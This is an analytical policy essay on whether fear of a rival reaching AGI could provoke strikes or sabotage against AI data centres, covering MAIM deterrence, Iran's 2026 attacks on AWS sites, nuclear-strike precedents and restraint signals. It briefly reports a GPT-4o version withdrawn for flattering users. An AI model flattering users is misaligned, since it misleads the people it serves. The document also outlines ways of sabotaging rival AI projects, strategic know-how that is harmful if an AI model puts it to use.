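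Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a first step towards the ultimate goal of self-improving superintelligence. So Chinese leaders have heard the idea from their own industry, whether or not they accept it.

China also has a practical reason to avoid a contest over who reaches AGI first. In written testimony to the House of Representatives' committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. He wrote that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. Beijing could respond by concentrating on areas where it is stronger, such as manufacturing. But if it came to believe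 that AGI would decide everything, this spending gap would give it good reason to give up hope of winning peacefully.

Mueller raises the possibility that China will choose to be a "fast follower". It would copy the discoveries American companies had paid for and rely on being better at putting them to use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company well enough to use it against them. A fast follower would put a lot of effort into espionage but would have no reason to bomb the companies it was learning from.

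Fast following suits China's present position, a few months behind and still able to study what American companies release. It would become less attractive if those companies kept their best models private and improved their security, because China would have less to copy. A fast follower might therefore start to consider force when its usual ways of catching up stop working, even if it has not yet fallen further behind.

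Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story is widely believed. A serious military project would probably be kept secret, so the lack of public evidence is only moderately reassuring.

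### Attacks by the leader

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. This suggests a danger that Schmidt leaves out: the United States might reach AGI first and attack China to keep it from following. Such an attack could be more likely than one by the follower, partly because a country that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, whereas Schmidt's follower has to act on a forecast. The leader might also have AGI's help in planning the attack.

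The leader would have this motive only if it expected the follower to catch up, and it would have to act before its lead ran out. Such an attack would still risk nuclear retaliation from China. Sabotage would be much safer than bombing, and forecasters such as Kokotajlo expect a leader to use it to make its lead permanent.

Fear of one kind of attack could cause the other. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects that seeming close to superintelligence will provoke its rival to attack, and so concludes that it should attack first. The leader's strike would then be pre-emptive, not preventive. This could happen even if neither side wanted dominance.

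### What the CNAS report recommends

The best-known discussion of an American strike concerns a different situation, in which China overtakes the United States. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who works at CNAS, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. The paper recommends that the government run a scenario exercise on how and when it might act to prevent China from building AGI. Its nine recommendations also include preparations to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and diplomatic channels with allies and with China.

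Stokes writes that a surprise breakthrough, in robotics for example, might bring China close to AGI. In that case, he writes, the United States should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China has AGI. Officials would have to decide which sites to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. He also wants the government to study diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks.

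Stokes discussed the idea again at an online event on 3 September. According to a South China Morning Post article quoted in ludditus's *Look who wants to start another war!*, he said agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He was asking them to prepare for a decision and did not call for an attack on China now.

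Some of the coverage overstated the proposal. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, presented a proposal to study strikes as a proposal to carry them out. The newspaper's own headline, which had the US "urged to consider" strikes, was accurate.

Even the accurate version deserves criticism. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit in Washington, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". Stokes could reply that officials who have thought about a strike in advance are less likely to order one in a panic. Applying the intelligence standards he asks for might also show them how weak their evidence was.

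Stokes's scenario is Schmidt's with the countries reversed. The United States has fallen behind, expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage, and considers bombing the rival's data centres. An American think tank treats this as worth planning for, which is some evidence that link 5 is not absurd, since Chinese planners may be making similar preparations. The think tank's work could also make an attack more likely, because Chinese officials who read that Washington is considering strikes have a new reason to hide their progress and plan strikes of their own.

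## What an attack on data centres could achieve

The leader would have more than one data centre, although the trailing player in Schmidt's scenario speaks of only one ("Bomb your data center"). Whether an attack would be worth the retaliation depends on how much of the leader's compute it destroys, how quickly the leader can replace it, and what the trailing player does in the meantime.

### What a strike destroys and what survives

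A strike can destroy a data centre's building, power and cooling equipment, and chips. It also interrupts the work running on those chips. In Schmidt's story, that work includes most of the leader's research, because its million AI programmers run on chips. A strike would therefore hurt a company with automated research more than one that relied on people.

The AI itself is harder to destroy because it is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. During a long training run, engineers regularly save the model's state so they can resume after a fault. If they keep a copy at another site, they would lose only the work done since the last copy. The company's methods and most of its researchers, who generally work elsewhere, would also survive.

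### How concentrated frontier AI is

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November was Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 came second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, came third with 824. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the campus's capital cost at $39.3 billion and its computing power at the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit.

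Even so, no single site holds much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that 13 large American data centres together had about 15% of it in late 2025. If the world total has kept growing 3.3-fold a year since then, New Carlisle now has about 2%. The largest site's share is not clearly rising, because Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or also grown about 3.3-fold a year.

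Frontier training is more concentrated than AI compute in general, because one training run needs many chips working closely together. But the leading companies have several sites where they could train. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six American sites, and its June projections imply that the New Carlisle site provides at most about two-fifths of the six sites' combined capacity. Google has chips at more than a dozen sites. Epoch AI also notes that a large site can run many jobs at once for different users, so an attacker could not assume that the biggest building held the most advanced model.

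### How long replacement takes

Money would not be the main obstacle to rebuilding after an attack. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion. At that rate, they spend as much as New Carlisle cost every three weeks.

Construction is slower. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months to build the shell of a data centre in most American markets, and an average wait of four years for power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI developers' biggest sites go from empty land to operation faster, in under two years, though reaching a full gigawatt can take between one and 3.6 years. A bombed site might reopen sooner, since its owner would still have the land, the permits and perhaps the grid connection.

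The leader would not have to wait for the destroyed data centres to be rebuilt, however, because others open all the time. Suppose a country's AI compute is on course to grow 3.3-fold in a year, and an attack destroys some of its existing compute but doesn't interrupt new deliveries.

| Share of compute destroyed | Time to regain the level before the attack | Compute a year later, compared with the original plan | Delay that remains a year later |
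|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 97% | 9 days |
| 50% | 4 months | 85% | 7 weeks |
| 90% | 6 to 7 months | 73% | 3 months |

An attack that destroyed 90% of the country's AI chips would cut its computing power to the level of almost two years earlier. A year later it would be only three months behind schedule, because the new chips would far outnumber the lost ones. This estimate is optimistic for the leader because it assumes that there are powered buildings ready for the new chips and that a war doesn't stop deliveries. It also leaves out the research the company could not do in the meantime.

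### Estimates of the delay

In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed as open research questions how states might sabotage each other's AI projects and how long it would take to build a data centre or produce chips domestically. There is now at least one quantitative estimate of how long an attack would delay a country's progress to superintelligence. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a post on LessWrong, combines a compute forecast with the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, and compares timelines with and without an attack. It estimates a delay of roughly one to five years.

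The length of the delay depends mostly on what the attacker hits. Destroying between 50% and 90% of existing compute in a single attack makes very little difference, for the reason the table illustrates. Attacking the few factories that make advanced chips has a peak effect nearly ten times as large, but only if it happens early, because stopping production achieves little once the leader has installed the chips it needs. Hitting both makes the delay shrink more slowly. The longest delays come from then destroying 90% of new compute every month, which amounts to fighting a long war.

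In these scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. An earlier attack gains more time, but the follower would have to launch it before anyone had much evidence that superintelligence was coming.

The leader could also respond by giving its surviving chips to its best company. Suppose that company has a quarter of the country's compute and uses 37% of that to serve customers, leaving about 16% of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 80% of the country's compute. The government gives the company 90% of what is left and tells it to stop serving customers, so it now has 18% of the original national total for research, slightly more than before. In the LessWrong model, this centralisation nearly offsets the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip factories, and it can turn a weaker attack into a net gain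 for the leading project.

According to the same post, a Chinese attack on American compute is almost infeasible. China would need to hit several dozen targets, more than the United States would need to hit in China, with forces less able to fight far from home. China also depends on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, so destroying the factories that make them would hold back its own AI. An American counterstrike could then leave China further behind than it was before the attack.

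These results come from one author's model and share the uncertainty of the software forecasts behind it. The model also assumes that the leader's government keeps funding construction at the planned pace. As the author acknowledges, private investors and insurers might refuse to pay for buildings that an enemy was bombing. The delay could then be longer. I wouldn't put much weight on the upper end of the range, but the reason the effect of one round of bombing fades so quickly is simple and doesn't depend on the model's details.

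*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes, for different reasons, that sabotage could slow AI but probably not stop it for good. As algorithms and chips improve and companies learn to train models across scattered sites, it argues, advancing the frontier will at some point no longer require large data centres. This limit on sabotage matters more to a government hoping to hold AI back for decades than to one trying to make up six months.

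### Whether a delay would restore the balance

A follower six months behind needs the leader to be delayed by about six months to catch up. A shorter delay may be nearly useless. In the earlier worked example of explosive growth, the leader is four times as capable as the follower two months before the leader's curve becomes vertical. If a strike stopped the leader for three months at that point while the follower kept going, the leader would be 2.5 times as capable when it resumed. One month later, it would again be four times as capable.

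A longer delay could reverse the lead. If a strike set the United States back two years and China lost no time, China would be 18 months ahead. The United States would then be the country expecting to be permanently dominated, and it would have just been attacked and have a large nuclear arsenal. To restore a balance, China would have to choose the length of the delay fairly precisely, or use the time to reach an agreement that both sides would keep. Choosing the delay that precisely looks impossible because the estimates are so uncertain, and the bombing would make an agreement harder to reach.

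The leader would probably also strike back at Chinese data centres. China has far fewer chips and would find them harder to replace under export controls, so equal attacks by each side would not bring the two countries level.

### Theft, sabotage and supply cuts

The follower also has less overt options than strikes. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that attempts to deny a rival its data centres will include cyberattacks and supply-chain interference as well as strikes. The table gives rough judgements for a Chinese attacker.

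| Method | What it might gain | Can China deny it? | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model or methods | No delay, but closes much of the gap at once | Usually | Low |
| Cyber sabotage | Probably weeks or months each time | Often, at least for a while | Moderate, higher if it does physical damage |
| Withholding minerals | A small delay, since buyers find substitutes | No | Mostly economic |
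| Blockading Taiwan or attacking chip factories | Possibly years if early, little if late | No | Very high |
| Bombing data centres | Months, or a few years with repeated attacks on chip production too | No | Very high |

Theft is the only one of these that improves the follower's own AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model. A defender of MAIM commented beneath their article that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

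Hackers could corrupt a training run or shut down a site's power or cooling. According to the LessWrong post, such attacks tend to work only once, because each one reveals a flaw that the defenders then fix. After a few attacks, companies would probably disconnect their most important clusters from outside networks. Hacking can also be dangerous for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

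*AI Sovereignty* adds an even cheaper method, in which a rival could run information campaigns to stir up existing resentment of data centres and the power and water projects that serve them. Local opposition has already helped to stop American projects without any known foreign help. No one could measure the delay such a campaign caused, but no one could measure the attacker's responsibility for it either.

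### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's cloud-computing data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these are believed to be the first data centres deliberately targeted from the air in a war.

AWS divides each region into zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that the loss of one zone doesn't bring down the rest. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which the system was not designed to survive. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists three large banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem among the customers affected. The drones damaged the structures and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems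 caused further damage.

Many customers recovered within days by moving elsewhere. EnterpriseAM, a news site whose own servers had failed, reported that Careem and several others were running again after moving to AWS data centres in other regions. EnterpriseAM had moved too, and restored its missing data by hand from local copies.

The buildings have taken much longer to repair. Iran hit the sites several more times, and *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reports that AWS expected at the time that repairs would take months. In mid-September, more than six months after the first attack, AWS said that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS said it was replacing the damaged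 infrastructure and would give an update "in the coming months".

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The Iranian news agency Fars said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify the role such centres play in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but nobody has shown publicly that the attack affected those tasks. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim.

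Iran attacked the data centres when the United States and Israel were already bombing it, and it was not trying to hold back a rival's AI. The attack is therefore no evidence that a government would start a war over AI. Iran also had much less to lose by it than China would have by attacking the United States in peacetime. The sites were ordinary cloud facilities a short flight from Iran, whereas the largest AI data centres are across the Pacific from China.

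The AWS case is better evidence about the effects of a strike. Cheap weapons put large facilities out of use for more than half a year, but most of their work resumed elsewhere within days or weeks. AWS could not recover data that had no copy elsewhere. A frontier AI company could easily copy its model to another site but would struggle to find a spare gigawatt of chips.

Iran later threatened a site built for AI, the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI is due to use. The newsletter Memorandum reports that a military spokesman made the threat in a video released on 3 April. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 the campus will have the computing power of two million H100s, about two and a half times what New Carlisle has now.

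In August the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, took the March attacks as the starting point for a research project on such sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that power shortages, slow permits and local opposition could push some frontier computing abroad, and that Gulf states offer cheap energy and investment. Besides attack, it warns of theft, local laws that compel disclosure, and host governments using their position as leverage in a dispute. It argues that reinforced buildings and air defences may not reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones, and that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a site's physical safety.

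The paper sets out questions for later work and does not estimate how likely or harmful an attack would be, but its subject bears directly on Schmidt's scenario. A rival might expect a milder response to an attack on a data centre in the Gulf than to one on American soil, and might find a local partner to carry it out. If the United States moved a large share of its frontier training abroad, bombing data centres would become more effective and less obviously suicidal.

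### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes for much the same reason that Schmidt's trailing player attacks a data centre. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for her article "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), found that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. Iraq lost a possible route to plutonium and had to turn to enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult. But its leaders had not committed themselves to a dedicated weapons programme before the raid, and the raid led them to start one in secret. By a widely repeated account, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Ten years after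 the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, which may have mattered a great deal. The raid gained time, but that time was useful mainly because the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The war was unrelated to the raid, and nobody had planned it or the inspections in 1981.

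Countries don't always redouble their efforts after an attack. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help, and Syria doesn't seem to have tried again. It was a poor country that relied on foreign expertise and soon fell into civil war. The United States has several companies able to build frontier AI and hundreds of billions of dollars a year to spend on it, so it seems much more likely to rebuild.

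Sabotage has an equally uncertain record. Researchers discovered the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds, and Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000. Some American officials estimated that the worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, but the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing throughout. Stuxnet did not start a war, which is a point in favour of covert methods, but Iran learned to protect its systems better after the worm was discovered.

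In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon soon said the delay was closer to two years. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, international inspectors could not confirm where it was. The stockpile resembles a model's weights in that each is its programme's most valuable product and is small enough to hide.

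Eight months later the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again, in a longer war. Iran never had the chance to rebuild undisturbed, so nobody can say how long the 2025 strikes alone would have delayed it. But the repeated strikes fit the LessWrong model, in which an attacker that wants a lasting delay has to keep attacking.

The closest parallel to a superpower facing a rising nuclear rival is the American response to China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when the United States considered an attack but never carried one out. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the decade. Drawing on declassified files, the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe how his administration studied air strikes and sabotage, and in July 1963 had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, in which he showed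 no interest.

A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance too little to justify the risks of an attack, and that even a successful attack might only gain time. In September President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but this one used enriched uranium, so they had misunderstood part of the programme that some officials had wanted to destroy.

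China tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years later, and the United States learned to live with it. President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972. A well-informed government had found the forecast of intolerable danger persuasive, but the forecast was wrong. The comparison is imperfect, because a Chinese bomb could not improve itself, and the United States in 1964 was far ahead and had a great deal to lose. The follower in Schmidt's scenario would be weaker and more frightened. But like the United States, it would be unsure whether it had found everything that mattered and what it would do when the delay ran out.

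## Proposals for keeping a lead from provoking an attack

Proposals for preventing an attack on data centres target different links of Schmidt's argument. Some would make an attack fail or not worth launching (link 5). Others would convince the follower that the leader won't use its AI to dominate (link 3), and others would slow the research that makes the leader's advantage grow (link 1). The best known is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Schmidt helped propose. Its supporters expect rivals to be ready to sabotage each other's AI, and want to use that threat to restrain the leader.

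### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If every state expects its rivals to disable any bid for dominance, none gains by trying, and no state has to bomb a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of escalating measures that a worried state could take. It would start by spying. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example through an insider who tampers with a training run, before moving on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Air or missile strikes on data centres come near the top of the scale, with wider hostilities above them.

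They also propose ways to stop a small attack from growing into a war. Governments would explain the steps of escalation to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a conventional strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear attack. Companies would build their largest data centres far from cities to keep casualties low. Inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, would let each side check on the other without learning its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

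If the leader remained vulnerable to milder sabotage, the follower in Schmidt's TED story would have an alternative to bombing. But that alternative might not last, since cyberattacks tend to work only once. After a few attacks, the follower could be back in the same position, with relations much worse than before.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM in the month it appeared. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are easy to disrupt because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful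 state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This shows that a state could interrupt a rival's project, but to deter a bid for permanent dominance it would have to stop the project for long enough to matter, and one round of attacks probably wouldn't do that.

Another objection is that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a company can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems build the next generation. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that vague threshold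 by taking down the power grid.

Everyone would notice a national blackout, however, while research is automated gradually and inside companies. AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace grew a good deal during 2026 while people still chose the research questions. So even a Chinese analyst who had seen the estimates would have struggled to say how close the company was to the line.

The RAND researchers also feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides watch each other with growing suspicion and one of them misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja, who blame this danger on the race itself, answer that agreed rungs and inspections would reduce it. The full version of their proposal may do so, but they accept that a minimal version needs no treaty, and threats are much easier to adopt than inspections. Threats without inspections would produce a situation much like the one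 the RAND researchers describe.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Mazarr thinks MAIM inverts that logic, because MAD kept the peace by making a first strike futile, while MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim of AI sabotage might have none of the advantages of a country under nuclear attack, which could see the missiles coming, would know who had fired them and could be almost sure of hitting back.

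Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful. They argue that a state would sabotage a project because the project was a threat, so the state would not need to survive an attack first. The prospect of sabotage could also deter a leader even if it would never learn who was responsible. They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

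That answers the objection, but it also means the success of MAD is not evidence for MAIM. Iran is a poor guide to what would happen between the United States and China, because it has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear-armed country in the lead could deter sabotage by committing in advance to massive retaliation.

MAIM may also fail to deter because the leader would lose its project by stopping, just as it would in a successful attack. Suppose the project is worth 100 and an attack would have a 70% chance of ending it. Continuing is then worth 30 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. The threat works only if an attack would do the leader more harm than the loss of the project, or if stopping brings some reward, such as proof that the rival has stopped too.

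Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a leader determined to continue. It could push the leader towards less risky research methods, and the leader would have to spend money and time protecting its project. A leader that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then consider what they call "sober next steps". Their reply makes MAIM more believable as a way to slow the leader down, but those next steps presumably include the attack that MAIM was meant to make unnecessary.

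*Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, finds that the proposal doesn't yet meet established conditions for successful deterrence. The paper still credits Hendrycks and colleagues with recognising that states won't remain passive while others develop AI without limits.

### Protection and retaliation

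In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on AI projects: protect them, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to the attacker.

Protection includes air defences, concealment, stronger buildings and spare capacity. It doesn't depend on the attacker believing a threat or promise. But the defender has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can choose a target that is still exposed. Mueller expects private companies to resist measures that make them less efficient unless they see a need. Protection also does little to discourage cheap attacks. If a hack costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of causing a delay worth $1 billion to the attacker, its average payoff is $10 million, ten times its cost.

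Retaliation looks cheaper for the United States, which already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But it is hard to make a threat of retaliation believable when the attack is limited. Answering sabotage with equal sabotage might not deter a trailing state, because it might be glad to lose its own AI programme if the leader lost a better one. A state that expects to remain anonymous also has little reason to fear retaliation.

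Mueller notes that a government can make its threats more credible by putting likely targets near civilians, since an attack that killed many people would be more likely to escalate. MAIM's proponents instead recommend building data centres in remote places, which would make an attack less deadly but also easier to order. The choice depends on whether one thinks attacks on data centres are likely anyway.

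Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a national strategy of resilience, in which the United States would make its AI industry better able to survive attack and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. It aims primarily to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

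Rideout would weaken link 5, because the attacker would gain less. Its countermeasures would also weaken link 3, since a lead is less useful against a country that is prepared for it. Rideout would do less to reduce the follower's fear. A Chinese government that expected permanent domination might see American defences going up and decide to attack before they were finished.

The risk would be much smaller if China followed the same strategy. A follower confident of surviving whatever the leader invented would have little reason to start a war. Mueller also points out that many resilience measures threaten nobody, so one side can adopt them without alarming the other. Better tools for tracing attacks have the same advantage. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) likewise treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy. A government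 that saw the contest this way would be less likely to see losing a six-month sprint as final.

### Promises of restraint

A follower that trusted the leader to leave it alone would have no reason to attack, however large the gap between them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could earn such trust through restraint, which they define as deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, even if American AI became good enough to make that easy. The United States would keep its lead and could still use it in other ways.

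A government could make such a promise without intending to keep it, so the promise alone proves little. Patell and Guest therefore look at costly signals, which are actions burdensome enough to reveal a government's intentions or give it a reason to keep its word. They identify two problems. The "power shift" problem is that the promise has to hold after AI has made the United States far stronger, when penalties that look severe today might seem trivial. The "type shift" problem is that the people in power, or their aims, may change.

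Suppose that avoiding a war with China is worth 30 to any American government, and that dominating China afterwards is worth another 100 to an aggressive one. A restrained government would spend up to 30 to convince China of its good intentions, but an aggressive government would spend up to 130 to do the same. China therefore can't tell from money spent in advance which kind of government it faces. A penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate China could work, but it would have to be greater than 100.

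| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Funding research on AI that respects other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public pledge | A dominant state may not need a good reputation |
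| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A deposit held by a third party | The deposit may be too small, or the leader may seize it |

Patell and Guest's most concrete idea for a deposit is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the US government kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would never have to be returned, so the United States could not wait to get it back before attacking. But chips in such a country are easier for others to attack or tamper with, which is one of Brookings' worries about building data centres abroad.

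A more ambitious approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make domination difficult or impossible. American developers might build AI that couldn't design decisive weapons, or that would refuse to. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse requests reliably. The guarantee would have to cover new technologies the AI helped to invent and every later AI system it helped to build. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret system without these limits.

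Some of the proposed measures would be possible now. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The government could open its most secret weapons programmes to more scrutiny by Congress, or give Congress more say over a first strike. A bill from 2014 might not have covered such a strike, because it would have required the president to consult Congress only on conflicts expected to last more than a week, and a first strike using advanced AI might be over much sooner.

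Patell and Guest accept that no promise would fully reassure a government that was certain that the United States would be dominant and hostile. But real governments are less certain, and may doubt that AI can give decisive power, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use that power to threaten their survival.

The bargaining model of preventive war shows how much this uncertainty could help. With a large shift in power, peace was worth 1 to the follower and war was worth 2.5. If the shift may not happen, and the follower would otherwise keep its present strength, peace is the better choice when the follower thinks the chance of domination is below one in three. If it considers each of Patell and Guest's three conditions 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance is 51% and it attacks. If American reassurance lowers only the last figure, from 80%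 to 50%, the chance falls to 32% and the follower does not attack, so a promise that China only half believed could still prevent a war.

Mazarr proposes a mutual version, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its society against AI-assisted terrorism, cyberattacks and accidents. He thinks these smaller dangers are more likely than one country suddenly becoming dominant, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields.

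If he is right about that, links 2 and 3 are weak and there is less need for a promise not to attack. If he is wrong and progress becomes very steep, each side will have the strongest reason to break the promise when it matters most. AISI's tests of OpenAI's models suggest that some abilities can arrive suddenly. The resilience measures, which are the main part of his plan, would be worth having in either case.

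### A faster race or a slower one

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for moving quickly because it would shorten the ambiguous period before AGI. Her argument depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress through published test results and how much compute companies use. Once AGI existed, rivals could use it to simulate how a crisis might unfold, so they would be less likely to misread each other.

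Most of the benefits Kreps describes come from openness, and a slower race could be open too. Speed by itself gives governments less time to understand what they see and widens the capability gap. She acknowledges that a state open about its progress could lose out to one that wasn't. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives in the next few years, as the AI Futures Project now expects, the ambiguous period will be short even if nobody hurries.

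Miles Brundage, who takes the opposite view in the same volume, points to how companies already behave. In 2023 they sometimes held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test a model before release. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change, but says companies still released models with faults they could easily have found. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do.

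Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate faster than people can understand what is happening. The superpowers took years to develop the ideas and diplomatic habits that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable, but AI might transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. His case against speed is stronger than Kreps's case for it, although his evidence of carelessness comes from commercial products, and governments may be more careful with weapons.

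A study described in a RAND newsletter finds that the race could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing but both end up worse off than if neither had. This could explain why neither country slows down, even if both would be safer doing so. A RAND report that models the race mathematically treats each country's decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks.

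A simple game shows how much those risks matter. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 and losing is worth −10. If either country accelerates, both also suffer damage from accidents or misuse, averaging 4 in one case and 14 in the other.

| | Shared damage of 4 | Shared damage of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One accelerates alone | 6 for it, −14 for the other | −4 for it, −24 for the other |
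| Both accelerate | −4 each | −14 each |

When the damage is 4, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and both lose 4. Inspections would not help, because proof that the rival was holding back would only confirm that the race was easy to win. A threat of sabotage could help, because a country that expected to lose more than 6 from sabotage would no longer gain by accelerating alone.

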